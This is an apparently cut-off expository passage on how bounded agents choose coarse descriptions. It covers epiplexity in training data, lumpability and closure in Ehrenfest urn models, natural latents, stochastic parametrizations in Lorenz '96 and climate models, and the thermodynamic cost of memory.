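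Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks and estimated how much information they had absorbed. One method, prequential coding, takes the network's prediction loss on each item before training on it, subtracts the loss after training is finished, and adds up the differences. The total is the area between the training curve and the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the estimate is half a billion bits. Random data leave the curve flat, while simple data make it drop and level off right away, so both give small estimates.

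The prequential method is not rigorous, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not give a bound on the difference. Requential coding instead trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the relative entropy between their predictions at each step. This gives an explicit description of the student with a known running time, but takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger, although the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. For each computing budget, the researchers look for the network size and amount of training that make the total description shortest.

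The area under a training curve resembles predictive information, which can also be calculated as an area between two entropy curves. But predictive information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

### Three apparent paradoxes

In standard information theory, a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from short rules and ended with megabytes of learned strategy. A fixed calculation can increase time-bounded measures of information. In the cellular automaton experiments described earlier, rule 15 produced little entropy or epiplexity, rule 30 produced much entropy but almost no epiplexity, and rule 54 produced both.

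Standard theory also implies that the order of the data does not matter, since learning x and then y gives as much information as learning y and then x. Finzi and colleagues tested this by training transformers on chess games written with the moves either before or after the final board. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but reconstructing the moves from the board is hard. With enough computing power, putting the board first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, both networks did equally well on chess puzzles, but the one trained with the board first was better at judging which side was ahead.

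The third paradox concerns the idea that a network trained to predict data can learn at most the process that generated them. A mystery writer can choose the killer first, but a reader has to work out the name from the clues. Finzi and colleagues similarly made prediction harder than generation by hiding part of the input to four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells. With h bits hidden, the network had to narrow down 2^h possible inputs as it saw more of the output. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with h, and its epiplexity rose.

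In an easier version, sequences came from random Markov processes with eight symbols, and the network received only some of the transition probabilities. It learned to use those and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Its epiplexity was higher than when it had all the probabilities or none, because each of those cases required only one of the two skills.

### Structure in real data

Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small images, using the same number of tokens and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for each. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the information in all three. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. Images had the least, despite having the most information overall, because more than 99 per cent of that information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. The higher epiplexity of text may help explain why training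 on it improves performance on so many other tasks.

The estimated epiplexity, or learnable structure, of a dataset depends on its format and size as well as its subject. In an extrapolation to a trillion tokens, images had much higher epiplexity when encoded in larger learned units instead of pixels. If the data-dependent part of the loss shrinks as D^(−β), where D is the number of tokens, epiplexity grows as D^(1−β) once computing power is no longer a constraint. With β at 0.3, ten times as much data would contain about five times as much learnable structure.

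Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether data with more epiplexity produce more widely useful models. They trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks. With only five points, the correlation is suggestive but weak evidence (p = 0.05). They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training data for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the best earlier selection method and 42.2 with no selection.

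The results for synthetic text are less convincing. Text from a generator trained to maximise epiplexity raised another model's average score on language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from the same starting model without this training raised it to 76.0. The differences between generators were small compared with the variation between runs.

Even with a reliable estimate of epiplexity, an agent would not know which structure to keep. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much a model learns, not whether that knowledge is relevant to a particular task. A high value also means that the best model for the given time limit is long, which is a drawback for an agent with little memory.

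## Balls in two urns: when a coarse description predicts itself

An agent with little memory can choose to keep features that predict themselves, because it can forecast them without going back to the details. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest's urn model, devised in 1907 to study how gases approach equilibrium, has such a feature. In a small version, four numbered balls lie in two urns. At each step, someone draws a number from one to four at random and moves that ball to the other urn.

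Since each ball can be in either urn, there are 2⁴ = 16 detailed states. Counting the balls in the left urn reduces these to five. A count of three, for example, covers four detailed states, one for each ball that could be on the right. If the count is z, the chance of drawing a ball from the left urn is z/4, so

P(z → z − 1) = z/4

P(z → z + 1) = (4 − z)/4.

The probability of each future count depends only on how many balls are on the left now, not on which ones. The count is therefore itself a Markov process, and an agent that knows only the count predicts future counts as well as one that knows where every ball is. In the long run, the count has an entropy of about 2.03 bits, compared with 4 bits for the detailed state.

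Now suppose that ball 4 is sticky and moves only half the times its number comes up. With two balls on the left, the chance of dropping to one is 3/8 if the sticky ball is among them and 1/2 if it is not. The count alone no longer determines the odds, and earlier counts help predict the next one. In the long run, a count of one drops to zero 23.2 per cent of the time if the previous count was zero, but 21.4 per cent if it was two. After a zero, the lone ball on the left has just moved there, so it is less likely to be the sticky one.

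One more distinction solves the problem. If the agent tracks how many of the three ordinary balls are on the left and which side the sticky ball is on, its description has eight states with exact dynamics of their own.

### Lumpability

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the general condition for this. A Markov process is strongly lumpable under a coarse-graining if the summary states form a Markov process, with the same transition probabilities, however the detailed process starts. This happens exactly when, for any two groups of detailed states A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B:

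Σ P(i, j), summed over all j in B, is the same for every i in A.

The ordinary urn meets this condition, but the sticky one fails it because 3/8 is not 1/2. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in the natural world* that most coarse-grainings fail. Trying them all is impractical even for four balls, because their 16 states can be grouped in about 10 billion ways.

Weak lumpability requires only that the summary be Markov for at least one starting distribution. Peng (1996) cites Kemeny and Snell's theorem that if any starting distribution works, the process's long-run distribution does too. A four-state example from Rosas and colleagues shows how little weak lumpability can guarantee. The example can be pictured as a person who announces coin tosses but makes each toss one step ahead. Each state consists of the toss just announced and the one still waiting. If all four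 combinations are equally likely at the start, someone who hears only the announcements hears a run of fair coin tosses. This is a Markov process, so remembering earlier announcements doesn't help predict the next one. But anyone who could see the waiting toss would know the next announcement for certain, a gain of one bit of information.

### Three kinds of closure

Informational closure rules out such hidden help. If X is the detailed process and Z the coarse one, Z is informationally closed when

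I(X_past ; Z_future | Z_past) = 0

for futures of every length. Once an observer knows the coarse past, the detailed past adds nothing to the forecast of the coarse future. The ball count passes this test and the coin announcements fail it by one bit.

This definition lets the observer use the whole coarse past, whereas lumpability requires the present summary to be enough. Suppose an observer of the ordinary urns sees only whether the left urn is fuller, the right urn is fuller or they are level. This description is not lumpable, because if the left urn holds three of the four balls, the urns will be level at the next step with probability 3/4, but if it holds all four, they cannot be. But every step changes the left urn's count by one, so the count alternates between odd and even. An observer who remembers how long ago the urns were last level can therefore work out the exact count. This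 makes the description informationally closed, but forecasting with it takes as much memory as keeping the count.

A coarse process is causally closed if two ways of sorting the past make the same distinctions. The first groups coarse pasts by what they imply for the coarse future, which gives the causal states of the coarse process's ε-machine. The second groups detailed pasts by what they imply for that same coarse future, which gives the states of what Rosas and colleagues call the υ-machine (upsilon-machine). The announced tosses are not causally closed, because all coarse pasts fall into one class while the detailed pasts fall into two.

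Rosas and colleagues proved that causal and informational closure are equivalent. An exact predictor cannot merge causal states, and for the same reason a coarse process that loses no information about its own future must already make every distinction needed to predict it. They take this to mean that someone who can set the number of balls in the left urn has as much control over future counts as someone who can place each ball individually. This interpretation assumes that the detailed description leaves out no hidden causes; otherwise, the result is only about prediction.

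Computational closure requires each causal state of the coarse process to be a merger of causal states of the detailed one. When the summary depends only on the present detailed state, causal closure implies computational closure. The converse is false. The announced tosses have a single causal state, which merges all the detailed ones, yet the detailed state still holds a bit that the coarse description lacks. A further theorem connects closure to Kemeny and Snell's lumpability. Under mild conditions, strongly lumpable groupings of the detailed causal states give informationally closed descriptions, while weakly lumpable groupings guarantee only computational closure. Existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings can therefore search for closed descriptions, although estimating the causal states of a large system from data remains difficult.

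One of their examples is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores patterns in the strengths of its connections and, given a corrupted pattern, tends to settle on the nearest stored one. Let the overlap with a pattern be the average, over all neurons, of the neuron's state times its value in that pattern. It is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. The input to neuron j is

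h_j = Σ (value of neuron j in pattern μ) × (overlap with pattern μ),

summed over the stored patterns. The probabilities for the next state therefore depend only on the overlaps. A network of 400 neurons has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, but if it stores three patterns, three numbers are enough to predict which memory it will retrieve.

### Symmetry as a source of closed descriptions

The count works in the ordinary urn because the balls are interchangeable. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) generalizes this. Suppose some set of rearrangements, such as renumbering the balls, leaves all the transition probabilities of a Markov process unchanged. Then grouping together all the states that these rearrangements turn into one another gives an informationally closed description.

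One process can have a hierarchy of closed descriptions, because a smaller set of rearrangements gives a finer description. With a sticky ball, only the three ordinary balls are interchangeable, which gives the eight-state description above. In the ordinary model, the two urns are interchangeable as well. Ignoring which urn is which leaves only the size of the imbalance between them, which has exact dynamics with three states.

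Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Descriptions based on the symmetries, such as which letter the network was approaching regardless of orientation, predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. Random groupings are a weak baseline, though, because they lump together unrelated patterns.

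A coarse description can be closed without symmetry. In a three-state process, one can merge *a* and *b* whenever both have the same chance of moving to *c*, even if the process tends to stay in *a* and leave *b* quickly.

Closed descriptions also save computation for an observer who has to infer the state from noisy readings. With 40 balls, an exact belief covers 2⁴⁰ detailed states, and Rosas estimates that a single update would take a supercomputer about two weeks. A belief about the count covers 41 states, and an update takes a few quadrillionths of a second. But this observer also adds up the readings of the individual balls, so its belief about the count can be less accurate than one based on all the readings, even when the count is enough to predict future counts. Balls seldom move, so several noisy readings of the same ball can correct one another, but the total doesn't show which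 reading came from which ball.

### When closure is approximate

Few real systems have interchangeable parts and exact dynamics, so an agent needs to know how far a description is from closure. For a Markov process in its long-run distribution, one measure is

δ = H(Z_next | Z_now) − H(Z_next | X_now),

the number of bits that the detailed state adds to a forecast of the next summary. If the process can reach every state from every other and has no fixed cycle, δ is zero exactly when the process is strongly lumpable. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) describes how researchers have used this condition to score candidate groupings, and *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) also uses information theory to look for groupings that are approximately lumpable.

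With the sticky ball, δ is about 0.012 bits, compared with 1 bit for the announced tosses. The loss grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so knowing the detailed state adds at most 0.12 bits to a forecast of the next ten counts. For the sticky urn, the total loss also can't exceed one bit, however long the forecast, because the only relevant fact missing from the count is which side the sticky ball is on.

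An agent may instead want to know how wrong its probabilities could be. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, measure the error by adding up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every detailed state. This total is 0 for a perfect forecast and at most 2. Their coarse model has transition probabilities between groups and a fixed rule for dividing each group's probability among its members. Starting from one group, they compare two ways of forecasting the next detailed state:

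- move between groups with the coarse model, then divide the probability among the detailed states
- divide the probability among the detailed states first, then apply the true dynamics

The largest total difference for any starting group is the one-step mismatch. After k steps,

error ≤ initial error + k × one-step mismatch.

Each step adds at most one mismatch, and the true dynamics cannot enlarge the error already present.

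For the sticky urn, with probability divided evenly within each count, the mismatch is greatest when one urn is empty. Suppose all the balls are on the right. The sticky ball has a 1/8 chance of being alone on the left after one step. The coarse model correctly gives a 7/8 chance that some ball will move, but divides it equally among the four balls, so the sticky ball gets 7/32. That is 3/32 too much, and the other three balls together get 3/32 too little, so the total mismatch is 3/16.

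By the eleventh step the guaranteed limit has passed 2, so it no longer rules out any error. The coarse model's actual error is much smaller, and it eventually shrinks to zero because the model and the true urn settle into the same long-run distribution. Michel and Siegle show that bounds of this type are tight in general, so some processes do have errors that large. But for a system whose starting state matters less and less over time, a steadily growing bound can greatly overstate the error in long forecasts. Weather modelers have the harder problem of deciding what to add when the missing detail does matter.

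### Would different agents choose the same variables?

The ordinary urn has closed descriptions with sixteen, eight, five and three states, so closure alone does not determine which one an agent will use. Two agents could predict equally well with quite different internal variables, and might then be unable to understand each other. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be sure that its variables have an equivalent in the other's model.

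They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, meaning one that it infers and does not observe directly. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
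- Redundancy: one can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because once the bias is known, one batch gives no further information about the other. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch is enough to identify the colour.

If Λ is natural, Bob's variable always determines it. Bob's variable explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain anything they share. Redundancy means that both parts contain Λ, so Bob's variable must contain it too. Alice can then translate Λ into Bob's terms, whatever they are. No weaker conditions would guarantee this. Bob is free to use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, so a variable that is always translatable must be recoverable from each of them alone.

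The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. If all biases are equally likely, the two majorities nearly always agree, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

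A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one requires a fact that can be determined with certainty from either part alone and that accounts for everything else the two parts have in common. The detailed states of the ordinary urn at two successive steps have no such fact. Three of the four balls stay where they were, so the two states have a great deal in common, but neither state alone shows which ball moved. If the states are 100 steps apart, almost the only thing they share is whether the count is odd or even, so this parity is very nearly a natural latent. Alice and Bob must both be able to recover the parity, but nothing guarantees that Bob can recover the count at either time.

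The theorem's assumptions are hard for bounded agents to meet. Wentworth and Lorell require Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide the world into parts. Each agent's variable must also explain the connection between the parts at least approximately, and an agent with too little memory may not be able to represent such a variable. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't give Alice a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection. That is plausible when an agent's task is to predict one part of the world from another, but they offer it only as an intuition.

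### Closed but useless

A description that maps every state of the world to a single summary is perfectly closed, because it never changes and so predicts its own future without error. A stream of pure noise can also be closed, since nothing in the detailed past helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues count both as computationally trivial because each has only one causal state.

This test excludes empty descriptions but not irrelevant ones. The parity of the ordinary urn's count has two causal states and exact dynamics, so an agent can predict it forever with one bit of memory. But parity is useless to someone betting on which urn will be fuller, and so is the size of the imbalance. The gambler can start with the distinctions that affect the bet (left fuller, right fuller or level) and split any group whose members have different chances of moving to another group. The states with three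 and four balls in the left urn must then be separated, as must the matching states on the right. This leaves the five counts, which are the coarsest description that determines which urn is fuller and meets Kemeny and Snell's condition.

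## Weather models: replacing what the grid cannot resolve

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically tens to hundreds of kilometres wide, and stores the average temperature, humidity and wind in each. Unlike the count of balls in an ordinary urn, these averages are not enough to predict their own future values, because thunderclouds much smaller than a box change them by carrying heat and moisture upwards. Modellers therefore add a parametrization, a formula or learned rule that stands in for processes too small for the grid. It uses the stored averages to estimate how fast those processes change them, a rate meteorologists call a tendency.

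Parametrizations are hard to test against the real atmosphere because nobody knows what every cloud was doing. Researchers often test them instead in a toy atmosphere that Edward Lorenz introduced in 1996, where they can calculate everything.

### Deleting the fast variables

The two-level Lorenz '96 system has slow variables Xₖ, which represent large weather patterns around a circle of latitude, and a group of small, fast variables Yⱼ attached to each. Lorenz suggested that the fast variables could represent convection, the rising of warm air that produces thunderclouds. The equations are

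dXₖ/dt = −Xₖ₋₁(Xₖ₋₂ − Xₖ₊₁) − Xₖ + F − Uₖ

dYⱼ/dt = −cb Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − cYⱼ + (hc/b)Xₖ

where Uₖ is hc/b times the sum of the fast variables attached to Xₖ, and the Xₖ in the second equation is the slow variable to which Yⱼ belongs. The products of neighbouring variables imitate the way winds carry air along, the terms −Xₖ and −cYⱼ act like friction, and F is a constant push that keeps the system moving. The number c sets how much faster the Y variables change, b sets how much smaller they are, and h sets how strongly the two levels interact.

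Arnold, Moroz and Palmer (2013), in *Stochastic Parametrisations and Model Uncertainty in the Lorenz ’96 System*, used 8 slow variables, each with 32 fast ones, and set F = 20, b = 10 and h = 1. One unit of time corresponds to about five days, because at that scale errors double about as quickly as in the real atmosphere. They treated the full system of 264 variables as the truth and built a forecasting model by deleting the 256 fast ones. This removes the second equation and leaves Uₖ in the first without a value.

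To replace it, they ran the full system for about 40 simulated years and looked at how U varied with X. When c was 4, the best-fitting cubic was

U_det(X) = −0.198 + 0.575X − 0.0055X² − 0.000223X³.

When X is 5, this formula gives 2.5. But the true U varied around the cubic with a standard deviation of about 2.1, because the same X can occur with many different arrangements of the fast variables.

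A deterministic parametrization uses the cubic alone. A stochastic one adds a random error e(t):

U = U_det(X) + e(t)

e(t) = φ e(t − Δt) + σ√(1 − φ²) z(t)

Here z(t) is a new random number at each time step, σ is the typical size of the error, and φ is the fraction of the error that carries over from one step to the next. Arnold and colleagues measured a σ of 2.12 and a φ of 0.993 from the full system. Each step covers 36 simulated minutes, so an error fades by half in about two and a half simulated days. Independent errors of this size would mostly cancel, typically moving X by only 0.07 over one simulated day, while the persistent ones would move it by 0.40, if nothing else affected it.

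### Forecasts with and without noise

Arnold and colleagues chose 300 starting points, spaced 50 simulated days apart, and ran 40 forecasts from each. Such a set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and its spread should reflect how uncertain the outcome is. Every forecast began with the true values of the slow variables, so all the error came from the parametrization and the numerical time-stepping. With the cubic alone, the 40 forecasts from each starting point were identical, so the ensemble showed no uncertainty.

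Forecasts three days ahead were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than quoting long-run frequencies. As the size and persistence of the noise varied, the score ranged from about 0.5 to 0.65 when c was 4, and from about 0.7 to 0.82 when c was 10. Adding independent noise of the measured size to the cubic improved the score, and giving the noise the measured persistence improved it further. On a second score, based on how unlikely the outcome was under the forecast, the cubic alone did worse than quoting long-run frequencies.

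Forecasting was easier when c was 10 because the fast variables then changed much faster than the slow ones. The real atmosphere has no such gap in speed, so the harder setting is a better guide to it. More elaborate noise, such as noise that grows with the size of U, improved the forecasts further in the harder setting but made little difference when c was 10.

They also tried giving each forecast its own version of the cubic, with slightly higher or lower coefficients. These ensembles were less skilful and less reliable than those with noise. Each forecast still followed one fixed curve, whereas the true U drifts above and below the curve from one day to the next.

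Persistent noise also made the model's long-run climate more accurate. In *Simulating weather regimes*, Christensen, Moroz and Palmer (2014) then changed the external forcing of the toy atmosphere, which altered its regimes (recurring circulation patterns). Schemes with persistent noise captured these changes well.

### Memory and noise

Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig showed in the 1960s and 1970s what happens in general when one eliminates variables from a system. Suppose a slow variable x and a fast variable y obey

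dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = x − 10y.

One can solve the second equation for y and substitute the answer into the first:

dx/dt = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−10(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−10t) y(0).

This equation is still exact, although it no longer contains y apart from its starting value. The integral is a memory term, which appears because past values of x changed y and those changes affect x now. The last term depends on the starting value of y, so it acts as noise to someone who observes only x and doesn't know that value. Here the last term soon dies away, but in a chaotic system the deleted variables keep producing new fluctuations.

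The exponential in the memory term decays to almost nothing within a few tenths of a time unit. If x barely changes in that time, the integral is close to x/10, and a formula based on the present state works well. If the decay rate were 1 instead of 10, the model would need a much longer history of x. A wide gap between fast and slow variables therefore makes parametrization easier.

Storing the memory term exactly would save no space in this example. The value of the integral, m, obeys dm/dt = x − 10m, which is the equation for y starting from zero. Deleting y therefore saves a bounded agent space only if the agent approximates the history.

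Freitas, Biferale and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the importance of stochasticity in closures of turbulence* that the exact equations for nonlinear systems also have a memory term, a noise term and a part that depends on the present, but usually can't be written in a usable form. Researchers therefore have to approximate them, often with neural networks.

Wei, Qadeer and Stinis (2026), in *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling*, focused on the memory term. They trained Mamba, a network that carries forward a running summary of its past inputs, to estimate the missing U in Lorenz '96 from the history of the slow variables. Over 100 test runs of 20 time units each, its errors averaged about 6 per cent of the size of the true values, compared with about 26 per cent for an older type of network with memory and about 46 per cent for a polynomial with persistent noise.

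These figures show that the history contains a lot of information about the deleted variables, but they come from an easier problem than Arnold's, because Wei and colleagues set F to 10 instead of 20. With F at 20 and c at 10, slightly different starting states of the full system lead to unrelated weather within about four time units, so no model could stay within 6 per cent of the truth for 20 time units. The comparison also puts the noisy scheme at a disadvantage, because random noise cannot make a single run follow the truth, though it should make an ensemble's spread realistic.

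Freitas and colleagues focused on the noise. They used a shell model of turbulence, which represents a flow by one complex number for each size of eddy, with each size half the one before. Their full model included 40 eddy sizes. The reduced model kept only the larger eddies, and a neural network with added noise supplied the two missing sizes that directly affect them. To measure how uncertainty grows, they ran 1,024 simulations from each of 256 starting points.

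In the full model, a microscopic disturbance spread to the largest eddies within about the time they take to turn over. The reduced model with noise reproduced this growth with a modest delay. When the researchers switched the noise off after the first step, the delay became much longer, especially for the smallest eddies the model kept. They had trained the network with noise, so removing it might have put the deterministic version at a disadvantage, but a simpler parametrization and other ways of disturbing the starting state led to the same conclusion.

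### Why real ensembles are overconfident

A grid box with a given average humidity might contain one large storm or dozens of scattered clouds. *More reliable forecasts with less precise computations* (2014) describes how researchers measure the effect of such differences. They average a simulation fine enough to represent individual clouds over larger boxes, then select the cases in which a standard parametrization would give almost the same tendency. The true tendencies in those cases vary widely.

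According to *Addressing model error through atmospheric stochastic physical parametrizations* (2014), atmospheric motions follow a power law across scales, so there is no clear gap between the scales a model resolves and those it omits. Errors on the smallest scales can therefore grow and spread to larger ones.

A deterministic parametrization gives all ensemble members the same tendency whenever their grid-scale states match. The members then differ only because they start from slightly different conditions, and they stay too close together, so the real weather falls outside their range too often. *A personal perspective on modelling the climate system* (2016) reports that ensembles without random parametrizations are generally overconfident in this way, especially in the tropics, where small-scale processes have a large effect.

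Forecasting centres correct for it by randomly changing the tendencies. Early schemes did this separately at each time step, according to *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction* (2011). By 2013 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts was multiplying the tendencies from its parametrizations by one plus a random number. If the parametrizations give a heating rate of 2 °C a day, one member might use 2.6 °C and another 1.4 °C. Arnold and colleagues reported that this method and a second random scheme had reduced the forecasts' biases and made their probabilities much more reliable.

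Multiplication adds no uncertainty when the formulas give a tendency of zero. In Lorenz '96, the true U varied widely even where the cubic gave zero, and studies of simulated convection have found the same problem.

In a real forecast it is hard to tell how much of the spread comes from the starting conditions and how much from the parametrization. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026) separated the two in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*. They made 20 slightly altered copies of each of 300 true states and ran every copy 20 times with different random numbers. The noise made the ensembles reach their final spread sooner, particularly when it was persistent, but did not increase that spread, which depends on how much the weather varies in the long run.

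One scheme drew the coefficients of its cubic formula from a probability distribution that reflected the uncertainty in the fit. There was enough data to determine the coefficients almost exactly, so at first the forecasts spread hardly more than those from a single cubic with fixed coefficients. An agent can therefore know the best formula almost perfectly and still be very uncertain about what will happen, because the formula gives only the average effect of the missing detail.

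They also trained normalizing flows, neural networks that can learn the whole distribution of U for a given state. With persistent random inputs, these networks gave slightly more accurate forecasts than the cubic with persistent noise. But the cubic's spread matched its errors slightly better 10 and 15 days ahead, and its long-run climate was closer to the truth. The cubic with persistent noise had a climate score of 0.031, where zero is a perfect match, compared with 0.042 for the cubic alone and 0.052 to 0.072 for the main networks. A simple formula may do so well only because Lorenz '96 has simple statistics. Even the best ensembles became more overconfident in longer forecasts.

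*Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation* (Dong, Yang and Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to two-dimensional turbulence. It uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to sample a possible effect of the missing scales at each step, and it makes the random inputs persist over time.

### Learned parametrizations in climate models

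A network that estimates tendencies accurately on stored data can still fail inside a climate model. Its errors alter the next state it receives as input, and over thousands of steps the simulation may drift or crash. Wang, Yadav and colleagues (*climt-paraformer*, 2026) trained a transformer to imitate an existing convection formula, then ran it inside a model of a single column of air. The simulation remained stable for 10 years. The network was most accurate when given about 100 minutes of past states, and less accurate with a longer history.

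The 100-minute result shows that a useful memory can be short, but a single column is an easy test of stability because it has no neighbouring columns for an error to spread to. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, report that climate models with learned components now also run stably with realistic continents and oceans, though at low resolution. They consider changes in climate a harder problem, because a network trained on today's weather has to work in conditions absent from its training data.

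They tested this by using the seasons as a substitute for climate change. They trained seven types of network to estimate the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes, using data from one season in one region, and then tested each network on the other three seasons. This gave 336 networks and 1,008 tests. Because some seasons are harder to predict, they divided each network's error by the error of a network trained on the test season. For every type of network, this ratio tended to rise as the difference between the training and test seasons increased.

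To check whether seasons are a fair substitute, they trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed best when the season changed also performed best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. This supports using seasons to compare networks, but does not show how large the errors would be in a much warmer climate.

The relation between a grid box's average humidity and its clouds depends on which small-scale arrangements are common, as well as on the laws of physics. If a warmer climate makes different arrangements common, the same grid-scale state could need a different parametrization, and no amount of data from today's climate would reveal this change. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues correctly note that the laws are the same in every season, but their conclusion that a network that had learned them would keep working does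 not account for a change in arrangements.

Adding physical knowledge helped the models generalize to new seasons. A formula for radiation at the surface, with only 38 adjustable numbers and separate rules for clear and cloudy skies, held up best when the season changed, but it was the least accurate in the season used to fit it. Networks that also treated clear and cloudy skies separately, but learned the rules from data, were more accurate than the formula and held up better in new seasons than ordinary networks.

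### How much should a model resolve?

Falasca (2026) argues in *The central role of scientific goals in modeling complex multiscale systems* that the right level of detail depends on what one wants to predict. He built a version of Lorenz '96 with 20 slow variables and 10,000 fast ones. The system is extremely chaotic, with tiny errors growing along about 3,800 independent directions. He then fitted a linear model with memory and noise to the 20 slow variables alone.

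When he applied a constant push about five times as large as a slow variable's normal variation, the linear model predicted the change in the average well, though it slightly overestimated its size. The push also changed how widely the true system varied. The linear model predicted no such change, because a constant push moves every run of a linear model by the same amount.

One reason to resolve more detail is to predict new climates. A model that simulates storms directly can calculate their response to warmer air from the laws of physics, while a parametrization fitted to past storms may get that response wrong. Researchers can also use a more detailed model to answer questions that nobody had in mind when building it. Falasca accepts that finer models improve the understanding of individual processes, but says they leave less computing time for ensembles. Halving the width of the grid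 boxes quadruples their number and usually requires time steps half as long, so each run takes about eight times as much computing time. The time previously needed for 40 runs would then be enough for only five, too few to measure a change in variability.

Falasca also notes that climate models became more complex between two generations of a major international comparison, with little evidence that the added complexity constrained large-scale feedbacks any better. In the next generation, some models overestimated the warming observed from 1981 to 2014. This is good evidence that a more detailed model need not give better projections. It is weaker evidence against grids fine enough to simulate storms directly, because those models still parametrized convection. Models with such fine grids would still need to parametrize smaller motions.

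It is easier to choose a model for a purpose when one can test it for that purpose. Weather forecasters can do so every day, but nobody can yet check a projection for 2080. Falasca points out that modellers can use data from an undisturbed system to estimate how it should respond to small pushes, which gives them a partial test. They also have to choose the right quantity to predict. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know how extreme floods will change, which depends on the variability of the weather as well as its average. A model like Falasca's linear one could predict the average well and still mislead them.

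## A driven physical memory: the energy cost of remembering what does not predict

A weather forecaster who tracks more detail uses more computing time and more energy, because every memory is a physical object. Physicists have worked out the least energy a memory must waste as its surroundings change. This minimum depends on how much of the stored information helps predict what comes next.

### The cost of erasing a bit

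In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Suppose a memory is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and someone resets it to 0 regardless of its value. Two possible states become one, so the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. At temperature T, they do so by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature. kT itself, about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at that temperature, is the typical energy of thermal jostling and a convenient unit for energies this small.

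Landauer's limit went untested for about fifty years. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory made from a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two energy wells. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released levelled off at the limit. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports that erasing bits stored in tiny magnets released heat within two standard deviations of the limit.

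### What a driven memory wastes

Nobody has to reset a sensor for it to waste energy, because a changing environment keeps pushing it into new states. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, calculated the waste for any system that responds to a random signal. They assumed that:

- the system stays in contact with a heat bath at a fixed temperature and starts in equilibrium with it
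- the system's next state depends only on its present state and the current signal
- the system does not act back on the signal

The signal can follow any random process, as long as it does not respond to the system. A signal that did respond could act like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches molecules and uses what it sees to extract energy from them.

Let E(s, x) be the system's energy in state s when the signal is x. Each time step has two parts. The signal first changes from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ while the system stays in state sₜ, which does work on the system equal to

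E(sₜ, xₜ₊₁) − E(sₜ, xₜ).

The system then relaxes to a new state while the signal stays fixed, exchanging heat with the bath.

Only part of the system's energy could be turned back into work. This part, the free energy, is on average

F = average energy − kT ln 2 × H(s|x),

where H(s|x) is the uncertainty in bits about the system's state for someone who knows the current signal. When the signal changes, the average energy rises by exactly the average work. The uncertainty changes too, from H(sₜ|xₜ) to H(sₜ|xₜ₊₁). The dissipated work is the work that does not become free energy, so

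W_diss = kT ln 2 × [H(sₜ|xₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ|xₜ)].

Mutual information is I(s;x) = H(s) − H(s|x), and H(sₜ) is the same before and after the change. Therefore

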